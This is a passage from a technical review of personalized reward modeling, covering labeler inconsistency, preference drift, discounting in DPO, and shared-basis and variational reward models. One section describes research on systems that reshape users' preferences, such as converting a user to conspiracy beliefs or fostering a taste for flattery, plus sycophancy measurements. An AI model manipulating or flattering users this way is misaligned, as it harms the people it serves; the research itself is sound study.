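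The highest accuracy a model can reach can be higher than the retest agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicts 72.8% of clear preferences and describes this as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. The model may be close to the limit, but the same agreement also allows an accuracy of 85%.

The ceiling applies to predicting single answers. If she picks her favourite four times in five on every pair, a model that always predicts her favourite still scores only 80%. The derivation also assumes her answers are independent. If she remembers her first choice, or picks the answer listed first both times, agreement and the apparent ceiling both rise, although we learn no more about her taste.

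### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by a person's own consistency. No per-user model can improve on the pooled model by more than this gap. The gap is small if people mostly agree or if each person is very inconsistent.

In the memory study, for example, the reward model uses the same weights for everyone and is 72.8% accurate. The ceiling is between 74% and 85%, so personalization could add at most 1 to 12 percentage points. A developer would need a better retest to know whether per-user models are worth building for this task.

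Nobody knows how consistent the Reddit TL;DR labelers are. If their retest agreement were 80%, the accuracy ceiling would be between 80% and 89%. A majority vote reaches 81 to 87%, so there would be room to improve by at most about 8 points, and possibly none. In P-SOUPS, the simulated users' answers are always consistent, so the ceiling is 100%, and a majority vote matches them only 51 to 59% of the time. A method can therefore gain over 40 points on P-SOUPS and almost nothing on Reddit TL;DR, even if it learns preferences equally well on both.

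### What random errors cost

Random errors also slow down learning. Suppose that each of her choices has a probability ε of flipping to the other answer, on top of the inconsistency that Bradley–Terry predicts. The chance that she picks A becomes p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the information that one choice carries about the reward gap becomes

$$\frac{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{p'(1-p')}$$

When p is 1/2, this is (1 − 2ε)² times the original quarter of a unit. If 20% of choices flip, 36% of the information remains, and she needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons. In the earlier example with four features, her own data would beat the population average after about 122 comparisons instead of 44. Flips do more harm when preferences are clear. At a reward gap of 3, the same flip rate means she needs almost 11 times as many comparisons, because her rare choices of the worse answer, which show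 how large the gap is, are hard to distinguish from flips.

A model that ignores the flips also underestimates her weights. Near p = 1/2 it multiplies them by 1 − 2ε, or 0.6 in this example, and more data doesn't correct the error. Clayton and colleagues derive the same factor for the effects that conjoint surveys estimate, and divide the estimates by it to correct them.

Some retest disagreement comes from near-indifference, so it does not measure ε directly. With normally distributed reward gaps, Bradley–Terry alone can produce the 32% of changed answers in the memory study. To measure ε, researchers would have to repeat pairs on which the person has a very clear preference. Agreement on such pairs approaches 100% without flips and levels off at 68% with 20% flips. The 73.9% agreement for "much" better answers suggests that people make errors beyond those Bradley–Terry predicts, though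 46 comparisons are few and some of the "much" answers may have been careless. Researchers can add errors to simulated users, as Poddar and colleagues did by flipping labels, but they need data from real people to know how many to add.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask how much better one answer is than the other. These grades can show whether people disagree or are nearly indifferent. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes looking for real disagreement between annotators by excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference. The extra question takes more effort to answer, and people may mean different things by "slightly" or "much" better.

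Grades also help when researchers turn ratings into preference pairs. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, people who read two answers and chose one had rated them 42 points apart on average, while people who called a tie had rated them 3 points apart. If researchers count every difference in ratings as a preference, they record many ties as choices.

Dropping weak preferences removes the noisiest answers but also loses useful information. The memory study trained its reward model only on pairs where one answer was "much" better, which cut 673 preferences to 291. If we treat all disagreement as random flips, the information in a choice is proportional to 2a − 1. That is 0.17 for a "slightly" better answer and 0.48 for a "much" better one, so about three weak preferences hold as much information as one strong one. The 382 discarded preferences therefore held roughly a third of the information.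 At the same rate, the woman with twenty pairs would keep about nine. Removing weak preferences from the test data also raises the highest achievable accuracy, so the result can't be compared with accuracy on all pairs.

Another approach keeps every answer and changes the response model. The simplest version adds ε to the Bradley–Terry formula, as above, so that one careless choice no longer distorts the weights. But twenty answers are too few to tell whether somebody is careless or has weak preferences, so ε has to be estimated from other people's answers or from repeated questions.

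Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, let the noise depend on the pair. Like Canal and colleagues, they use the ideal point model. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances of the two items from her ideal point, and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}\right)$$

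where Φ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. Say $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 and Φ is the logistic function. With squared distances of 1 and 2, she picks the closer item 71% of the time. With distances of 11 and 12 the difference is the same, but she picks the closer item only 53% of the time, because both are far from anything she wants. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs the same probability. Even when one item is exactly her ideal, the probability never exceeds 88%, so the formula always leaves some room for error.

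Nadagouda and colleagues designed the model to favour questions whose two items differ moderately, because they believed people answer unreliably when the items are almost identical or completely different. Their tests used synthetic data, a dataset of text summaries and a simulated robot. The political surveys give little support to this belief, since agreement there didn't depend on how different the profiles were. A retest could check whether it holds for chatbot answers.

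A developer could also give less weight to inconsistent people, but they are hard to identify. With eight repeated questions, the estimate of how often someone gives the same answer twice has a standard error of about 15 points, so a person whose true rate is 75% could easily score 60% or 90%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency, so these traits can't replace repeated questions.

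Excluding inconsistent people may also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Whether such filtering or weighting produces better reward models is still unknown.

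When a per-user model gives less weight to someone's answers, it shrinks its estimate of her preferences more strongly towards the population average. That is reasonable if she was careless. But her answers will look just as inconsistent if she wants short responses when she is in a hurry and long ones when she is curious. The model will then treat her as average when it should take her situation into account.

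## Preferences that change over time

A model with one fixed set of weights per person averages that person's old and new tastes. Suppose the woman with twenty pairs wants long answers in her first fourteen comparisons and short ones in the last six, with a reward gap of 2 each time. A fixed model then fits the same weak preference for length as the pooled model did for a population split 70 to 30. It gets her current taste wrong and treats her latest choices as inconsistency. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that any model that assumes fixed rewards treats changed preferences as wrong labels.

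Twenty answers rarely show whether a person has changed or is merely inconsistent. Suppose she chose the longer answer nine times in the first ten comparisons and five times in the last ten, as if her preference for length were fading. If we shuffled her choices at random, the two halves would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. To detect a fall from 70% to 50% in how often she chooses the longer answer, four times out of five and at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 93 comparisons before the change and 93 after it, and we would have to know when the change happened.

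Repeating questions at different intervals helps distinguish random errors from changing preferences. Random errors make a person contradict herself as often after a minute as after a month, whereas changing preferences make contradictions more common as time passes. A retest at a single interval, such as three days, can't separate the two.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 participants over three to five sessions within about two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On these repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. Agreement between two sessions'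 models fell weakly as the time between them grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Models fitted to only 60 choices have a lot of sampling error, but that error doesn't depend on the time between sessions, so the fall suggests that some people started to choose differently.

It is harder to tell why they did so. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a model should follow their later choices, but if they were tired, it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. For the 153 participants who were unstable both in their answers and in their fitted models, the error rate of per-user models was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable in both.

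### How quickly to forget

The simplest remedy is to give old answers less weight. Suppose that each new comparison multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by γ, a number slightly below 1, so that an answer from k comparisons ago counts γᵏ as much as the latest. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. For a long history it is

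$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \gamma^k\right)^2}{\sum_k \gamma^{2k}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.95, the effective number of comparisons never exceeds 39, however many she makes. The variance of each estimated weight therefore never falls below 4/39, or about 0.10. In our earlier example, people's weights vary around the population average with a variance of 0.09, so without shrinkage, estimates from her own data would never be more accurate than the population average.

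A γ closer to 1 reduces the sampling error but keeps more outdated answers. To find the best balance, suppose each weight takes a random step of variance q after every comparison. The error variance of the discounted estimate is

$$\frac{4(1-\gamma)}{1+\gamma} + \frac{q\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} \;\approx\; 2(1-\gamma) + \frac{q}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

The first term is sampling error and the second is error from drift. Their sum is smallest when 1 − γ = √q/2, at which point each term equals √q and the total is 2√q.

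No other way of weighting her answers does appreciably better. Let V be the error variance just after a comparison. Drift raises it to V + q, and the next comparison adds a quarter of a unit of information. In the long run the two effects cancel, so 1/V = 1/(V + q) + 1/4, and for small q the solution is again about 2√q. Observing her for longer doesn't reduce the error variance below this level.

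The table shows the balance for q = 0.002, which moves a weight by about 0.2 over twenty comparisons.

| γ | Effective sample | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.211 | 0.009 | 0.219 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.121 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.119 |

Even the best discount here is only as accurate as using the population average. Shrinkage helps again. If people's tastes vary around the average rather than drifting ever further from it, a model that combines discounting with shrinkage can reach an error of 0.055, the same as it could reach with 28 comparisons from someone whose tastes never changed.

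Asking her more often also helps, because q measures drift per comparison. If she answers four times as often, q falls to a quarter of its value and the floor falls by half. With only twenty answers, though, a γ of 0.95 makes little difference. It leaves the equivalent of 18 answers, and her oldest answer still counts 38% as much as her newest.

### Discounting in DPO

Son and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies each pair's term in the DPO loss by a factor that depends on its age:

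$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(s(y_{w,i}) - s(y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here T is the current time step and $t_i$ is the step at which the person made choice i. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. The discount depends on elapsed time rather than the number of comparisons, so the person's earlier answers lose weight even when they give no new ones.

The method comes with a guarantee for simplified language models whose scores are linear in d features. It limits the regret, which is the reward lost by using the fitted model instead of the best model for today's preferences. With n pairs and a total drift of at most B, the regret is at most of the order of

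$$\frac{d\sqrt{B}}{n^{1/4}}$$

up to logarithms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bounds for fixed preferences. The guarantee is useful only if total drift stays limited. If tastes keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound rises with more data, which fits the floor we derived above.

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In one test, they spread 10,000 pairs of answers over 100 time steps. One reward model picked the preferred answers before a change point, and another picked them afterwards. Across the tests with sudden changes, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. Its advantage was largest when the change came late and reversed most of the choices. The two methods did about equally well when the change reversed 70% or fewer of the choices, or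 when there was no change. In another test, opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO stayed above 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO fell to around 55%.

These experiments had far more data than one person provides. With 100 pairs per time step and a γ of 0.95, NS-DPO still had the equivalent of about 3,850 pairs. In a test where preferences switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the true date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. The exact value of γ may not matter much, since any value between 0.5 and 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in a small synthetic test.

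### Updating after every answer

A system can also adjust its estimate after each interaction instead of refitting a model to weighted old data. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, do this for summaries of product reviews. They describe a user by weights on ten aspects of a product, such as its scent or packaging, which add up to 1. The user scores each summary, and the system updates every weight:

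$$w_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta f z_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta f z_j}}$$

In this formula, f is how far the score lies above or below the user's recent average, $z_k$ is the share of the selected reviews that concerns aspect k, and η is the step size. A good score raises the weights of the aspects that the summary covered. Each aspect keeps a small minimum weight, so one that the user has stopped caring about can recover. However, η shrinks as interactions accumulate, so late feedback moves the weights less than early feedback did. This is the reverse of discounting and should slow the response to a late change.

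Roy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. The estimated weights lagged behind this change. A version that chose review sentences partly at random gradually caught up. One that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well, because it kept showing sentences about the old interest and so received little feedback on the new one. In a separate study, 61 people preferred summaries written for a given scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but that study didn't test whether the system can follow a change in preferences.

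### How much real people change

PRISM-X is the longest follow-up of real chatbot users. In 2023, participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI models to behave. About two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their own statements, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. When offered the chance to edit their statements, 46.8% did. The average edit changed 121 characters, or about twenty words, which the researchers consider small. The only theme that became significantly more common was wanting personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

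Stable statements don't prove that people's choices are stable. People easily agree with something they wrote themselves, and they often keep a general wish while changing what they mean by it in practice. Someone who asked for "concise" answers in 2023 may still want them, but now count three paragraphs as concise. People may also never mention things that affect their choices, such as length. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's stated preferences may not match their choices. To test whether choices were stable, they would have had to show participants the same answers again.

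Ratings of everyday preferences suggest more change, at least around events in people's lives. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure is 45.7%. Some of this movement is surely noise. A comparison with changes after cancelled events would show how much, but the researchers don't make one. Most participants also worked in data annotation or AI training, so they were far from typical.

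An assistant could learn about such changes from what people mention in conversation. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated users who mention a life event, such as a promotion, without saying how it changed their preferences. All 25 language models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. The average difference was modest, since outdated preferences made up 29.2% of wrong answers instead of the expected 25%. On a sample of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 27% and 58% correctly when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding a sentence that stated the new preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. Asking a person whether something has changed may therefore help more than many further comparisons.

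### Preferences that depend on the situation

Discounting suits lasting changes, but the woman may want short answers only when she is in a hurry and still like detail at other times. If she is in a hurry for half of her comparisons, a fixed model again averages her two preferences, while a model that discounts heavily learns whichever one she showed last. A model with the situation as an input can learn both, but each estimate rests on ten comparisons instead of twenty, which doubles its variance from 0.2 to 0.4. Shrinking both estimates towards her overall average recovers some of the lost precision.

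A situational preference returns when the situation recurs, so a developer can't recognise one before then. In the meantime, the system has to handle an answer that doesn't fit its stored description of the user. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists three options: revise the description, leave it unchanged, or keep the new observation separate.

Even when a language model has the right preference in its memory, it often applies it in the wrong situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The person's preference holds in both situations but should guide the answer in only one. In one example, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 still recommended skipping the urn and getting coffee elsewhere later. The eight models tested followed the preference in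 both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of scored pairs, and handled both correctly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. A language model generated the cases and another graded the answers, so these figures don't show how often real users meet the problem.

### Preferences that the system changes

An assistant can also change the preferences it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the system's actions alter the person's reward function as well as the state of the world. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first gives this content a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who gives it +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by his preferences at that moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

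Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive but creates another problem. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him that way. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time can have this effect. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

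If an assistant's flattery has taught the woman to enjoy flattery, discounting her older choices offers no protection, because faster discounting makes the model fit the new taste sooner. Her choices don't show whether she would have welcomed the change beforehand, and Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe both influence that most people would find objectionable and influence they would find desirable.

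Evidence that chatbots change real people's preferences in this way is thin. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate each message in the PRISM-X conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. When a chatbot's reply scored one point higher, the person's next message scored about 0.06 points higher. When a person's message scored one point higher, the chatbot's reply scored 0.15 points higher. The effect on people is a small correlation in how they write within one conversation, and it may have nothing to do with what they prefer. A proper test would randomly assign people to an assistant that adapts to them or one that doesn't, then have both groups choose between the same answers months later.

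## Describing each person as a mix of shared reward functions

The examples so far assumed that we know which features of an answer matter to people, such as its length or warmth. A language model represents an answer with thousands of unnamed features, and one person makes far too few choices for us to estimate a weight for each. Several methods therefore use many people's choices to find a few reward functions that the whole population shares, then describe each person by one weight per function.

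### Shared functions and personal weights

The simplest version writes the reward of user u for response y to prompt x as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Here e(x, y) is an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the prompt and the response. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues take the embedding from an existing reward model, which they keep frozen. That model's final layer normally combines the embedding's 4,096 numbers into one score. LoRe replaces this layer with V, a matrix with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a reward function that combines the 4,096 numbers into a different score, and the K columns together form the basis. One column might score brevity and another warmth. The vector $w_u$ holds the person's K weights, and the reward is the weighted sum of the K scores.

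With five shared reward functions and 1,000 users, V contains 20,480 numbers and each user adds five more, for a total of 25,480. A separate weight for each user and feature would require about 4.1 million numbers.

Developers first fit V and the weights of all seen users together. User u chooses response A over B with probability $\sigma(\Delta^\top V w_u)$, where Δ is now the difference between the two responses' embeddings, and training maximises the likelihood of all users' choices. Each user's choices shape V and that user's own weights, and affect other users' weights only through V. LoRe averages the loss within each user first, so someone with ten pairs influences V as much as someone with a thousand.

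When a new user arrives, the developer freezes V and fits only that user's weights, w. The K scores are then known features, so this is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns and no misleading local optima. Fitting V and w jointly does create such optima, because the model multiplies the two unknowns together.

A larger K, the number of shared reward functions, can represent more kinds of taste but leaves more to learn about each new person. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that best predicted held-out choices.

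### Five choices from a new user

Suppose training has produced two reward functions, one for brevity and one for warmth. A man whose choices were not used in training compares five pairs of answers. For each pair, the table gives each function's score for the answer he chose minus its score for the answer he rejected, and the probability that each of two fitted models assigns to his choice.

| His choice | Brevity | Warmth | Any weights allowed | Non-negative weights that sum to one |
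|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer, cooler | −2 | −1 | 70% | 27% |
| Longer, warmer | −1 | +1 | 94% | 73% |
| Shorter, much warmer | +1 | +2 | 88% | 88% |
| Longer, equally warm | −1 | 0 | 77% | 50% |
| Shorter, equally warm | +1 | 0 | 23% | 50% |

If the weights can take any value, the best fit is −1.2 for brevity and 1.6 for warmth, which would mean he likes warm answers and dislikes short ones. The standard errors are 1.1 and 1.5, so five choices are too few to be confident of even the signs. Shrinkage pulls the estimates toward the population average. If people's weights on each function have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is −0.35 for brevity and 0.74 for warmth. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds uncertainty into the factorisation.

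LoRe allows only non-negative weights that sum to one, so it can't represent his dislike of brevity. The best fit is 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth, which treats him as indifferent to length. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help.

With a single function, the rule permits only a weight of 1, so everyone gets the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users with opposed tastes. With one function, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of held-out choices, while a model with signed weights predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%, because it could learn a function and its opposite and give each user whichever matched their tastes.

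If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, m independent tastes need m + 1 functions instead of m. Brevity and warmth therefore need three functions, rather than four with one for each direction. If the three functions form the corners of a large enough triangle, it contains every combination of tastes that people hold, and the weights can reach any point inside it. But the corners are mixtures, such as "long and fairly cold", so the functions no longer correspond to single tastes.

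### What the other methods assume

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds on the ideal point model. Its K prototypes are themselves ideal points, and a person's own ideal point is a weighted average of them. If P holds the prototypes and A is a learned linear map, the reward is minus the squared distance between the answer and the ideal point:

$$-\lVert A(e - Pw_u)\rVert^2 = -e^\top M e + 2e^\top M P w_u - c_u, \qquad M = A^\top A$$

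The last term depends only on the user, so it cancels in every comparison. The middle term is the earlier factorisation with V = 2MP. The first term is the same for every user and penalises extremes, which lets PAL represent someone who likes medium-length answers best. Under LoRe's linear form, to the extent that length is a direction in the embedding, anyone who prefers long answers to medium ones must also prefer even longer answers to long ones.

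PAL's weights are also non-negative and sum to one, so everyone's ideal point lies between the prototypes. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes vary with the prompt while each person's weights stay the same. A prototype could then represent a preference for detail on technical questions and brevity in small talk.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights. Its method, PReF, chooses a good starting point for the joint fit to avoid poor local optima. It arranges the choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of answers, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Training then refines these patterns. Results varied much more from run to run when training started from random values instead.

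This starting point requires many people's choices on the same pairs, which PRISM lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to supply 50 users' preferences for each PRISM prompt. PReF shrinks a newcomer's weights towards zero rather than the population average, so before the newcomer's first answer it predicts 50% for every pair, even when nearly everyone prefers the same response.

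*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned basis with named features. It starts with a questionnaire of up to about 100 questions, each with a few possible answers. GPT-4o reads the questions and answers, but nobody's choices, and proposes 20 features, such as how much humour an answer contains. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. FaST learns only one weight per feature for each person, and the weights can be negative. Because each question has several answers, FaST uses an extension of Bradley–Terry in which the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

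With FaST, a person can see which features affect the answers she gets. The method doesn't need other users' choices, but it does depend on GPT-4o proposing the right features and on the small model scoring them well.

P-DPO, introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), applies the mix in the language model instead of the reward model. It represents each user by soft tokens, which are learned vectors placed before the prompt, as in *PRISM-X*. In the version with a shared basis, V is a bank of K sets of soft tokens, and each user's set is the weighted sum $Vw_u$. If each set has ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, separate sets for 1,500 people would take 61 million numbers, while a bank with K = 10 takes about 410,000, plus ten weights per person.

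Training adjusts the bank, the weights and the language model together. As in *PRISM-X*, the loss for each pair has one DPO term with user u's own tokens and one with the generic tokens that newcomers get:

$$-\alpha \log\sigma\big(s_u(y_w)-s_u(y_l)\big) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(s_0(y_w)-s_0(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s_u$ and $s_0$ are the DPO score s(y) computed with each set of tokens, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A linear mix of tokens doesn't produce a linear mix of rewards, because the tokens pass through all the language model's layers. So fitting a newcomer's weights would mean training through the whole language model instead of running a small logistic regression. Li and colleagues don't do this, so a newcomer's choices have no effect until the next round of training.

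A model trained with P-DPO can also extrapolate a preference beyond its training data. Li and colleagues simulated ten users, three of whom always preferred the shorter of two summaries. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary has the highest reward for someone who always picks the shorter one, but a real person who likes short summaries would surely not want an empty one.

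Extrapolation can also help when the available answers don't suit a person's tastes well. One simulated user in *FaST* is Grog, a half-orc barbarian who prefers direct and aggressive action. A language model rated how well different actions suited him. The actions he had picked from the questionnaire averaged 2.9 out of 5, while new actions written by a model that Thonet and colleagues had fine-tuned on his fitted weights averaged 3.3.

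### What the tests found

Simulated users provided most of the positive results.

| Method | Who chose | Data from each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Simulated: longer or shorter Reddit TL;DR summaries | 10 pairs | 91.6% accuracy for unseen users |
| P-DPO | The same, in the tests of Chen and colleagues | At least 1,000 pairs from seen users, none from unseen users | 91.0% for seen users, 55.3% for unseen users |
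| PReF | 84 simulated users, each with two traits | 5, 10 or 20 pairs | Preferred to the original model's answers 77%, 83% or 85% of the time |
| PReF | 28 real volunteers | 15 pairs | Preferred to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time |
| FaST | 8 users simulated by GPT-4o (ELIP) | 50 choices among four answers | 75.3% accuracy, with 25% expected by chance |
| FaST | 10 fantasy characters simulated by GPT-4o (DnD) | 64 choices among three actions | 69.4% accuracy, with 33.3% expected by chance |
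| P-DPO | Real PRISM participants, with GPT-4o as judge | About five conversations | Preferred to pooled DPO 62–66% of the time |

The first two rows show that fitting a newcomer's weights can improve accuracy. PAL and P-DPO were about equally accurate for users seen in training, but P-DPO was close to chance for newcomers because it gave all of them the same generic tokens.

PAL did much worse in tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, scoring 56% after five answers and 61% after twenty. The simulated users in PAL's own test suited a model with two prototypes, while the users Shenfeld and colleagues simulated combined traits from seven dimensions, which suits a model that adds up signed weights. Each method did best on simulated users whose tastes had the form it assumes, so these comparisons can't show which form fits real people.

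On ELIP, FaST was about as accurate with 16 choices per user as with 50. Each choice among four answers shows that one beat three others, so 16 choices carry more information than 16 preference pairs. A reward model fully fine-tuned on each user's 50 choices reached about 72% accuracy. It took 50 minutes on a graphics processor for the eight users, while FaST took seven seconds on an ordinary processor. However, GPT-4o wrote the ELIP answers, proposed the features and made the choices according to three simple traits, so its features probably describe these simulated users better than they would a real person. FaST also has more weights than 16 choices can determine, so real people's careless answers could reduce its accuracy more than this test suggests.

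The PReF study's volunteers provide the table's best evidence from real people. Each made 30 choices without knowing that the first 15 trained the model and the last 15 tested it. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 57% to 77%. The basis came entirely from simulated users, so this result shows that it can carry over to real ones to some extent. But the study compared the personalised answers only with GPT-4o's default answers, not with those of a model that used the same weights for everyone. Such a model would also have won if most people like, say, a little more detail than GPT-4o gives.

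The P-DPO result on PRISM is weaker than it looks. It rests on 76 prompts from 20 people, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were newcomers, for whom P-DPO had learned no personal tokens. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked the participants themselves and found that personal tokens added little to pooled fine-tuning.

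Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on unseen PRISM participants with fewer than four pairs each, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model. But Eldagla and colleagues later traced inflated LoRe figures to a formatting error in its published code.

### Where the approach breaks

A shared basis can't represent a taste that lies outside it. Suppose someone's reward gaps follow a normal distribution, and a share ρ² of their variance comes from the basis functions. Even with unlimited choices, the fitted model ranks two answers in the order the person truly prefers with probability

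$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 75% if half the variance lies outside the basis, and 60% if nine tenths does. The model can't distinguish the person's unexplained choices from noise, so it treats an unusual person as an inconsistent one. Unusual people are also the most likely to have this problem, because training fits the few functions to the differences that explain the most choices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people whose ideal point lies outside the region between its prototypes, and they suggest learning new prototypes as people arrive. The equivalent failure in FaST occurs when a person has a taste that GPT-4o didn't name.

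A basis can also overfit its training pairs. In LoRe's PRISM experiment, 643 seen users supplied about 2,500 pairs in total, while a single basis function has 4,096 adjustable numbers, normally enough to reproduce every choice, whatever the reason behind it. Eldagla and colleagues found this overfitting on real choices from Community Alignment, even though the 200 people in their sample had a median of 225 pairs each. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training pairs but predicted only 61% of held-out ones, while the frozen reward model it was built on predicted 64%. Their own method, which penalises large reward directions, fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. Having few weights per person therefore doesn't prevent overfitting, because most of the adjustable numbers are in V. If V reflects accidents of its training pairs, even carefully estimated weights won't represent a newcomer's preferences.

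Even when the predictions are good, the weights themselves may not be unique. For any invertible matrix R,

$$V w_u = (VR)(R^{-1} w_u)$$

so training can replace V with VR, change everyone's weights to match, and leave every prediction as it was. The man with five choices had weights of −1.2 for brevity and 1.6 for warmth. If training had instead produced one function for brevity plus warmth and another for brevity minus warmth, his weights would be 0.2 and −1.4. Nothing in the data favours either description, so neither pair of numbers measures how much he likes warmth. Only the combined direction $Vw_u$ has a fixed meaning.

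LoRe's rule on weights removes much of this freedom, which is an argument for it. FaST avoids the problem by fixing the features in advance, but the separate weights of features that nearly always occur together, such as detail and length, are still uncertain.

The lack of a unique solution also affects shrinkage. If training doubles every score and halves every weight, the predictions stay the same, but a fixed penalty on the squared weights becomes a quarter as strong, so a new person's estimate depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalising the size of the combined direction instead of the weights. Retraining may also mix the old basis arbitrarily, so weights saved from the old version can't be used with the new one. A developer who plans to retrain has to keep each person's original choices and refit the weights.

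## Variational preference learning

Methods built on shared reward functions have to solve a small fitting problem for each new person. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces that fitting with a neural network called the encoder. The encoder takes several of a person's labelled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector z, a list of numbers that represents that person in the reward model. The distribution's width is supposed to reflect the uncertainty about z, so it should be wider for someone who has made three choices than for someone who has made thirty.

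### From labelled pairs to a latent vector

A frozen language model first turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding. For every labelled pair, a small network called the pair encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response into one vector. An attention layer then merges these vectors, using the whole set to compute each pair's weight. The result is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z.

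The reward model draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new response and computes a score r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as before. Because a neural network computes the score, z can do more than set weights on a few shared functions. For example, it could represent a preference for detail only on technical questions.

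In the language experiments, z had 512 or 1,024 numbers, although the encoder received at most eight pairs per person. Eight choices are too few to fit that many numbers directly, but the encoder can produce them because it has learned from many users which choices go together.

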